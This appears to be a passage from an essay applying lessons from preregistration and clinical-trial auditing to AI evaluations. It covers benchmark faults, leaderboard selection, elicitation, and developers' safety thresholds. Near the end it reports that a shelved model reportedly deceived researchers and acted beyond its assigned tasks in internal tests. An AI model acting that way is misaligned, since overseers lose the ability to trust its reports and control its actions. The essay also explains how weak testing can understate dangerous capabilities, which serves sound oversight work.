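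The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in 2024. Its notice, quoted in Market Designer's *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), listed the lack of preregistration for the analyses behind the title's claim, the choice of outcome measures "with knowledge of the data", and misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test. According to the critics, the project began as a study of the decline effect, the tendency of findings to shrink when researchers repeat them.

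In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica disclosed that she had been a reviewer in the investigation. She added that the paper also claimed to have preregistered its pilot studies, but that she could find only a handful of those plans. Reviewers had questioned the account of the pilots before publication.

When Bak-Coleman first asked whether an analysis plan existed, the authors were unsure but thought it might be in their documentation. After the retraction, they posted a statement and a plan for a new submission. According to comments under Jessica's second post, they called the episode an "embarrassing mistake" and contested some of the objections. One critic replied there that the problem went beyond a mistaken sentence, because the design could not support the conclusion and the authors had withheld some results that did not fit or moved them to the supplement.

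The objection about design would hold even if the plan had been found. The laboratories adopted all the practices at once and there was no comparison group, so the project could not show that preregistration or any other practice had raised the replication rate. Gelman commented that missing plans, unsupported causal claims and internal contradictions are common in published research, and that the journal had held this paper to a higher standard than most. His comment seems fair, but a higher standard is appropriate for a paper that recommends preregistration on the strength of its own preregistered analyses.

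### Arguments on principle

Some supporters of preregistration do not think the case for it depends on studies like these. Meta Eindhoven's *Scientific reform* argues that it may be practically impossible to show empirically that a practice improves science, and looks for a logical justification instead. If a researcher claims to have limited her risk of a false positive, her peers should be able to check that she did.

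Philosophers of science call a test severe if it would probably have exposed a false claim. Suppose two psychologists each report an effect with p = 0.03. The first ran only the analysis in her plan, so if the effect did not exist, she had a 5% chance of a significant result. The second had all the freedom of Simmons's simulated researcher, which raised that chance to 61%. The articles may look identical, and only a plan lets readers tell them apart. The null result for the 193 pairs does not undermine this argument, which concerns what readers can know rather than how authors behave. But if plans are vague or deviations are hidden, readers still cannot tell how severe a test was.

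The main objection is that severe tests of statistical claims do little for psychology if its theories are weak. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that what researchers can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that preregistration does not improve the match. For example, a theory might hold that thinking about money changes how people treat others. A psychologist could preregister the prediction that it makes them less generous and confirm it, but she could also have fitted greater generosity to the theory, so the study never put the theory at risk.

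The objection is correct about theories, but preregistration still adds something. The psychologist has learned, with a known risk of error, that her participants became less generous. A plan is also more useful when theory is weak, because a weak theory leaves open choices of measure and model that a strong one would dictate. Gelman similarly thinks that preregistration cannot turn bad science into good science, but that it makes strong-looking results harder to get from bad science and so reduces the motive for running sloppy studies.

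Researchers can still add exploratory analyses to a preregistered study, and Bakker's team notes that they can even preregister them. Other critics nonetheless fear that plans discourage exploration and lead to dull, unsurprising papers, and this fear may itself deter people from preregistering. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54% of the respondents who had never preregistered a study worried about losing flexibility. Van den Akker's matched studies give some reassurance, because journals took about as long to accept the preregistered ones (258 days against 269) and other researchers cited them slightly more often. But these figures cover only published studies, not ideas that researchers dropped because they did not fit a preregistration form.

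### How to report a deviation

Data can violate an assumption of the planned test, and Claesen and colleagues warn that following a faulty plan exactly would be bad statistical judgement. But researchers have a reason not to report such changes. In the same survey, 45% of respondents without experience of preregistration feared that a deviation would cost their study credibility, and 17% of those with experience said this had happened to them.

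Claesen's team recommends listing every deviation in the main text, in its own paragraph or behind a direct link, and explaining each one. As in a drug trial's report, authors should also say when they made each change. Where possible, they should run the planned analysis too, so that readers can see how much the change mattered. One study in Claesen's sample did this for exclusions. Its plan allowed the researchers to drop participants who failed a check question, but they also dropped four who had ignored the instructions. They reported the two groups separately and said that including the four changed none of the results.

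*Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, draws on a survey of 34 psychology journal editors to offer a standard framework for such statements, and urges journals to include it in their policies. A common format would also help settle which changes are too small to mention. One team in Claesen's sample disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80, while other researchers did not consider a difference of that size a deviation.

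Van den Akker's team reported that it had deviated from its own plan. It had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but left them out after realising that the ordinary articles contained nothing comparable. The article gives this reason and both results, p = 0.96 without those hypotheses and p = 0.98 with them.

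## Where choices enter the evaluation of frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Evaluating an AI model is an experiment, and the people who run it face many of the same choices as a psychologist or a trial statistician. They must choose the tasks, the prompts that present them to the model, any tools the model may use (such as a code interpreter), the number of attempts at each task, the scoring rule and the summary score. Developers can compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with its own scoring rule.

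Until recently, developers routinely quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, when they released a model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in a real open-source project. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it stood before programmers addressed it, and writes its own fix. Tests that the model has not seen then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. The model solves the problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

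Developers advertise their models with such scores, so they gain from a high one. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In those tests they gain from a low score, because it supports the case for releasing the model. Careless testing can therefore help the developer, as careless work can help the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. Testers who write a clumsy prompt, withhold useful tools or stop after one attempt will find less danger. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the effort they put into bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

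The same benchmark can be used for both advertising and safety assessment. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, and for years it also published coding scores at each launch. A test that marks correct answers as wrong understates a model's ability, which makes the advertising too modest and the safety assessment too reassuring.

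### A list of the choices

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices open to researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI models, such as tests of whether a model bargains as people do. It likens these choices to optional stopping, outcome switching and selective reporting in research on people. The table pairs six of them with close equivalents in clinical trials.

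| Choice | How a researcher could exploit it | Equivalent in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Switch versions after seeing the first results | Changing the drug after a disappointing start |
| Elicitation | Reword the prompt, or give one condition more computing time, until the expected result appears | Giving the rival drug too low a dose |
| Number of attempts | Run more attempts in some conditions than in others and report selectively | Optional stopping |
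| Excluded tasks | Decide which items count after seeing the answers | Dropping patients after unblinding |
| Grader | Change how answers are scored to suit the hypothesis | Redefining a "responder", as in Study 329 |
| Published results | Compute many metrics and report the best | Outcome switching |

Her list leaves out a choice that matters for many benchmarks, which is the group of people with whom evaluators compare a model.

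To show how these choices can affect results, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant first number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts (general instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, which gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of one experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

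Some of that spread probably reflects real differences, because models may vary in how prone they are to anchoring and a more distant anchor may change the result. The 2,430 results therefore do not all estimate the same effect. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether models show anchoring.

She also thinks that benchmarks leave less freedom than behavioural experiments because their tasks and scoring are fixed. That is true for a benchmark's designers once they have published it, but the people who run it still choose the model version, the elicitation method, the number of attempts and which scores to publish.

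### Model version and elicitation

Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) examined which model versions academic researchers test. They collected 112,303 papers, mostly dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and had a language model read the titles and abstracts. Of these, 18,574 tested a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI.

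In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, and this gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from a higher tier.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18% of the papers with a readable full text gave the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, roughly the usual delay between submitting a paper and publishing it. Researchers finish testing before they submit, so the true delay is often longer and the gap smaller. The median gap is 3.83 points with an assumed delay of a year and 14.84 with no delay. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, it was 3.52, about a third of the headline figure. Papers lag behind the frontier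 under all of these assumptions.

Papers also say little about elicitation. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and researchers can often turn this mode on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of the abstracts and 21.2% of the available full texts disclosed the setting. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to any. Of all abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis often cannot tell whether the researchers tested an old model with a bare prompt.

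It is harder to say how much elicitation changes a score. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on some tasks than differences between model versions. Their own illustration, in which nine successive downgrades reduce a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to an estimated 9.9%, is weaker evidence. They interpolated six of the nine steps from other comparisons, and the three measured steps also replaced the model with an older one, so nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from elicitation.

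Even the wording of a prompt can affect the results. The benchmark *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far models' descriptions of alien creatures depart from familiar life. Rewording its prompt in five ways changed the scores and only partly preserved the ranking of the models. *AlienBench* advises against comparing scores obtained with different wordings.

### Number of attempts

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all of them succeed is p^k. A model that succeeds 80% of the time therefore has a 99.8% chance of passing if one success in four attempts is enough, and a 41% chance if all four must succeed.

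*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scoring rule changes results on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The Google team tested 18 models from several companies. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. One weaker model scored about 99% if a single success in four was enough and about 19% if it had to succeed every time.

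All three figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A pharmacy that uses a model to read prescriptions needs it to be right every time. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, so a test for dangerous abilities that allows one attempt per task will understate the risk. An evaluator who chooses a rule after seeing all three figures can pick the one that favors the developer.

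The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* also depend on how the team chose its questions. It kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The 85.8% is therefore a score on questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and is weak evidence of how often these models fail at easy tasks in general.

### Tasks and graders

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company had audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the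 hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

Faults like these lower scores, but the audit also found one that raises them. The problems and their solutions are public, and models may have seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. The audit was also unlikely to find tests lax enough to pass wrong answers, because it covered only problems that o3 had struggled with.

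Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but it can change a score a lot. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems and fails all 82 of the faulty ones. Dropping the faulty problems raises its score from 80% to 400 / 418, or 96%. Real models solve some of the faulty problems, so the actual change would be smaller. Still, a developer who examined only its own model's failures could justify every exclusion and get a biased score, much as a sponsor could by reviewing only the patients who did badly on its drug.

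OpenAI instead dropped the whole benchmark, explained why and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In one task, according to The Decoder, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. This time the auditors also looked for lax tests, which the engineers marked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. OpenAI made these changes of outcome after the results were in, but it disclosed and justified them, as COMPare had asked trialists to do.

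Benchmark designers often remove tasks before any scores are published, and some do not fully report what they removed or how. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, excludes questions that models answered too easily. It does not name the models used for this screening, the cut-off or the number of questions removed, and it acknowledges that the effect on the rankings is unknown. If one of the ranked models was used, the screening removed questions that this model answered easily but other models may not have.

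The choice of tasks affects some benchmarks more than others. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, the two leading models differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on eight of them and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on six, so selectively excluding a few tasks could help either company. The ranking in *FrontierMat* (2026), a materials research benchmark, is more stable. *FrontierMat* randomly resampled its problems 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. This shows that the ranking does not depend on a few lucky problems, but it does not protect against someone removing problems on purpose.

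Open-ended answers are often graded by another language model, which might give higher scores to models from its own family. *AlienBench* used a panel of three AI judges, and four of the ten models it ranked had a judge from the same family. Each of the four kept its rank when that judge was removed. This one check cannot rule out such bias elsewhere, but it is easy to run.

### Comparison groups

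A score of 82% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, reported a human score of 83.7% and for a time presented it as proof that ordinary people beat every model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%. SimpleBench has since struck out that claim. The human score came from nine participants, and the lead would have disappeared if one of them had scored about 16 points lower.

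*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, found that whether models outperformed people depended on the kind of image. GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human score in every category of questions about real images, but people beat all the standard models on simulated ones. *FlowBench* calls the comparison indicative because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. A company that wanted to announce a model with better-than-human spatial reasoning could accurately report the results for real images and leave out those for simulated ones.

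### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Companies quote these scores widely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model on the site at once before release, and that the scores of the versions they did not release stayed private. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

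If a company publishes only its best score, that score will tend to be too high, like the best of a trial's many outcomes, because each score depends partly on who happened to vote. The team tested this with its own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. That difference is within the margin of error, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

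The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their article gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. It added that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and disclosed this, while Arena was defending its own product.

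Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, just as a second trial exposes a false positive. But a company that tries 27 versions can still find the one that best suits Arena's voters, and its score will stay high even if the version is no better at anything else. Arena regards this as a benefit, since it helps companies find their best models. But outsiders cannot see how the other versions did, or how many attempts the published score took. In its first response, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this lets companies pick a winner and leave the rest unpublished.

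Arena agreed that if a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

### Documented selection and possible selection

Most of this evidence shows that a choice can change a result, not that anyone made the choice because of the result. Vaccaro created her 2,430 versions on purpose, and Kelly and colleagues published their scores under every rule. The leaderboard study comes closest to documenting selective reporting, because its team found real tests whose scores nobody published. But the team never saw those scores, so it could not check whether Meta had chosen the highest-scoring version.

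Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether researchers who doubt AI tend to pick weak models, or to publish when a weak model fails. If so, the models in papers with negative conclusions should lag further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This result does not support the suspicion, although the audit cannot detect selection by prompt or by task.

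This was one of three confirmatory hypotheses that Gringras and Salahshoor had registered in their plan, and the only one that could easily have failed. Another was that the median paper lags behind the best available model, and hardly any model can be ahead of the best one. The third concerned the distance between a tested model and a stronger version from the same family. It counted only papers for which a stronger version existed, so the result was bound to be positive, as they acknowledge.

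They also report that they used a cheaper language model than planned to read the papers, left two planned variables out of the analysis of negative conclusions, and did not run some planned checks. They state that they registered the plan before posting the manuscript, but that alone does not show that they registered it before seeing the data.

Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares the published scores of AI evaluations with earlier plans, as audits of clinical trials do with outcomes. *Frontier Lag* compares what papers conclude with what they tested, and OpenAI's audits check whether tasks are fair. Most evaluations have no public plan to compare. Chan and colleagues could study Danish trials from before registration because ethics committees had kept the protocols. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model would be the developer's own logs of every run, which outsiders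 normally cannot see. There are no data on whether the share of AI evaluations with a switched outcome is above or below the one-third typical of clinical trials.

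## Evaluation plans fixed before an AI model is tested

Most AI evaluations lack public plans, which a few researchers have begun to supply. Some have specified what developers should write in such a plan, and others have tested models under plans fixed in advance.

### What the reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. Many concern choices that an evaluator could exploit, such as the model version, the elicitation and the number of runs. The standard measures how fully a developer reports its tests, so a clear account of a bad test could still score well.

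One criterion requires a developer that concludes its model is below a risk threshold to state, at minimum, what result would have changed that conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the wording gives full credit to a developer that admits it registered nothing, but McCaslin's team clearly wants to stop developers from changing their criteria after seeing the scores.

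As a model answer, the team invented a developer that sent its conditions to British and American government institutes before testing. The developer would raise the model's risk rating if at least three of these five held:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help
- testers get round the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts
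- internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards

These conditions leave little to decide afterwards except what counts as "major". The developer could still change its interpretation if new facts came up, as long as it acknowledged the change.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws a broader framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice and lists preregistration among the steps before a test. But its working tool, which gathers public results automatically, includes only items that evaluators are likely to publish and leaves preregistration to separate registries. In the results it gathered, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their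 scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

### Plans for models that do not exist yet

A clinical trial has no outcomes until patients are treated, but a researcher can test a public AI model before registering a study of it. She can try 50 prompts in an afternoon, register the one that worked best and then run the study as if she had not seen the results. Her plan would be genuine and dated, but it would not protect readers against selective reporting.

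Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering a study to be run on a model that has not yet been released. Researchers tune their method on current models, then register the prompts, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. They run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released.

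The team tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of daily food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The team counted a result as a false effect if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. It tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 models, and registered its plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible new model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later, and five more models followed.

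| Comparison | False effects on one model | Still there on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Registered test, GPT-5.4 to Grok 4.20 | 7 | 1 |
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 6 |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 12 |

GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the registration, and the team disclosed that the plan's list of earlier models did not include it. The team's published figures show that using GPT-5.4 did not make the result look better. With the previous model, GPT-5.3, in its place, there would have been five false effects and none would have survived.

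The food-diary figures are weaker evidence than they look. A model that picked days at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of runs. If every false effect were luck of this kind, about 69% would disappear on the next model, and 73% did. The protocol would still have stopped the researcher, but a fresh sample of diaries might have too. Some of the peer-review effects were too large to be explained by luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed 13 of the 100 reviews to AI under two of the settings, and the next model with usable answers attributed none.

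A researcher who deliberately registered the most promising settings would still have failed at least 60% of the time. With models from only one company, the failure rate was at least 50%, though some of these samples were small. This approach requires a wait, which had a median of 10 days in this period. A developer that tests its own next model does not have to wait and could register the plan before training ends, although its staff may already have tried the tests on early versions.

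Readers also need to know that nobody edited the plan later. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, such as one where force is proportional to velocity. For each world, Zhang put the prompts, predictions, pass criteria and scoring scripts into one file and computed its SHA-256 hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. An automatic check blocked silent edits. To correct a flaw, Zhang would issue a new version, flag the change and leave the old file in place. Two AI judges scored every answer, and if they disagreed on more than 25% of a round, a person settled the disputed cases before any results came out.

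Three models each made five attempts at each of three worlds, and passed 6, 6 and 0 of their 15 attempts. A hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but it does not rule out earlier test runs, and Zhang controls the repository that holds the file. A copy in an independent registry would be stronger evidence of the date.

### Twenty broken tasks

An invented example shows what a plan has to contain. A developer gives a model 200 hacking tasks and will clear it for release only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below 20%. The model solves 34 tasks, or 17%. The upper limit is

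0.17 + 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 200) = 0.222

so the model fails. Staff then go through the tasks and decide that 20 are broken, including 8 that the model had solved. It has now solved 26 of 180, the upper limit is 19.6%, and the model passes.

| Analysis | Solved | Rate | Upper limit, usual formula | Upper limit, Wilson formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 34 of 200 | 17.0% | 22.2% | 22.8% |
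| 20 tasks dropped | 26 of 180 | 14.4% | 19.6% | 20.3% |

The staff may have acted honestly, since a lax test can pass a wrong answer and overstate what a model can do. But the model had solved 40% of the 20 tasks they dropped and only 14% of those they kept. If they had chosen the 20 without regard to the results, they would have dropped three or four solved tasks on average, and the model would still have failed.

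The plan would have prevented this if it had said, "The decision uses all 200 tasks, except any that reviewers remove before the model's first run, without having seen any model's results." Saying only "We will exclude broken tasks" would not have been enough. If a fault turns up later, the developer can report both figures, but the model stays uncleared until it passes on a repaired set. This applies E9's blind review to tasks instead of patients.

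The plan also has to name the formula. The Wilson formula is more accurate for low rates, and Thomas's team used it for its own results. It gives 20.3% after the exclusions, so the model would fail with or without them. A developer free to choose between formulas could clear the model with the usual one and defend the choice by citing a statistics textbook.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

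The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a stated level of ability. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the stricter safeguards in place. The company has kept a public log of later changes.

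| Date | Change or disclosure |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation |
| May 2025 | It exempted more kinds of insider threat from the security standard known as ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | It rewrote the whole policy |
| April 2026 | It clarified the threshold for automating AI research |
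| May 2026 | It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic's 2024 disclosure is a good example of how to declare a deviation because it tells readers enough to disagree with the company's decision. Anthropic explained that it considered the replacement tasks stronger, that the policy was ambiguous and might have required it to amend the text first, and that it thought the risk from weak elicitation was low.

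The timing of other changes raises more concern. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month that it first applied it. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the threshold. The new version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is probably harder to reach because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. The company said this clarified the threshold without changing its substance. None of this shows that Anthropic moved a threshold to let a model through, but an auditor of clinical trials would record when each change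 was made.

In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Some thresholds are fairly exact, such as one that is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, but a threshold without a test is like a registry entry that names an outcome without saying how it will be measured.

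*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. That is reasonable, but dropping those commitments still leaves outsiders with less to check the company against.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas of dangerous ability, and the top two levels in each are High and Critical. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. Assuming the worst also means that a developer gains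 nothing from weak testing.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. This is the right burden of proof, since an uncertain result counts against the model. But OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. Readers could judge the rewrite best if OpenAI applied both the old and the new criteria to the same results, as careful psychologists do after departing from a plan. Readers will also need to know which document applies, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate text that covers legal duties, notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

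Developers sometimes act on bad test results. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

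The decision was costly, which is good evidence that the tests mattered, but it does not show that the bar was fixed in advance. OpenAI had described an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use, so a formal hurdle existed. But "the bar" could mean either a pass mark the company had written down or a judgement it reached after seeing the model lie. The distinction matters more for models that pass. Only a pass mark fixed before GPT-6.1 Astra was tested could show that a later model passed because it was better and not because the bar was lower.

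### When the developer wants a null result

Most safeguards in medicine and psychology are meant to stop researchers from finding effects that do not exist. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities is closer to the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. It can follow its plan exactly and still get the answer it wants, that the model lacks these abilities, by testing badly.

Suppose the developer in the example had used a bare prompt and no tools, and the model had solved 26 of the 200 tasks. The upper limit would be 17.7%, and the model would pass without the developer dropping any tasks or deviating from the plan. A plan therefore has to set a minimum for elicitation as well as a threshold. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented report, one model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra tools, a larger budget and the best of five runs. They also warn that some developers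 report results only for models with safeguards on, which can look much less dangerous than the same models once someone has bypassed the safeguards.

Even if a plan requires a generous minimum of testing effort, meeting it does not prove that the testers found the best performance the model can give. An evaluator could check this with an older model whose best score is known, as a three-arm drug trial does with an established drug. If outsiders have scored 30% with that model and the developer's testers score 15%, a low score from those testers on the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

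In trials with people, too, a finding of no difference can favour the developer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Such a result would be a failure for a drug but is reassuring for an AI developer, so it needs the stricter reading that regulators give to non-inferiority trials.

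In a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group and a 50% success rate in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 16 percentage points worse to 16 points better. That excludes the 30-point gain in McCaslin's example but not a gain of 15. The developer should therefore state beforehand the largest gain it would tolerate, and claim safety only if the interval excludes it. Requiring people to finish a whole set of tasks can hide help with single steps, so the plan should include measures of those steps too.

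Laboratory trials are also slow, which is a bigger problem for AI models than for drugs because more powerful models may be available by the time a trial ends. Anthropic supported one such trial and called the results ambiguous, partly for this reason.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson that plans must be detailed applies best to AI evaluations. Psychologists' plans often failed because they left a choice open, as the 200-task example does. Evaluators can specify more than trialists can, because software runs most of an evaluation and the plan can include the code that runs the test and scores the answers. The plan still needs a rule that turns scores into a decision. Without one, developers could keep their scores and change their conclusions, as the AI agents in Alizadeh's study did with their estimates.

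Independent checking also carries over to AI evaluation, but it rarely happens before the tests are run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, because it sought such input only "as deemed appropriate". The review recommends that outsiders validate the methods rather than only supply information. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the reports on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, with little or nothing redacted. This is like Stage 2 of a registered report without Stage 1, since the review comes after the tests, when it is too late to ask for better ones.

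A registered report guarantees publication whatever the result, but nobody can guarantee a developer that it may release its model whatever the result, because the result is supposed to decide whether the model is released. The temptation to switch outcomes therefore remains, so more depends on the people who check the evaluation.

Declaring deviations works the same way as in a trial and takes less effort. Thomas's team and Anthropic both declared theirs in a few sentences. A developer can usually also rerun the test as planned, so that readers see both results.

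In a drug trial, each extra test adds a chance of a false success, but in a search for danger in an AI model, it adds a chance of a false alarm. A developer that corrects for this by making each alarm harder to trigger also makes its own model easier to clear. For example, if five independent tests each flag 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, at least one test will flag more than 99.9% of dangerous models and about 23% of harmless ones.

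| Alarms needed to raise the risk rating | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 23% |
| At least three | 6% | 0.1% |
| All five | 67% | Almost none |

McCaslin's hypothetical developer used the middle rule. The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, and the developer should choose before it knows how many tests have raised an alarm. Real tests are not independent. Poor elicitation would keep all five from raising an alarm, and then even the first rule would miss far more than 0.03% of dangerous models.

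### Reruns, leaks and surprises

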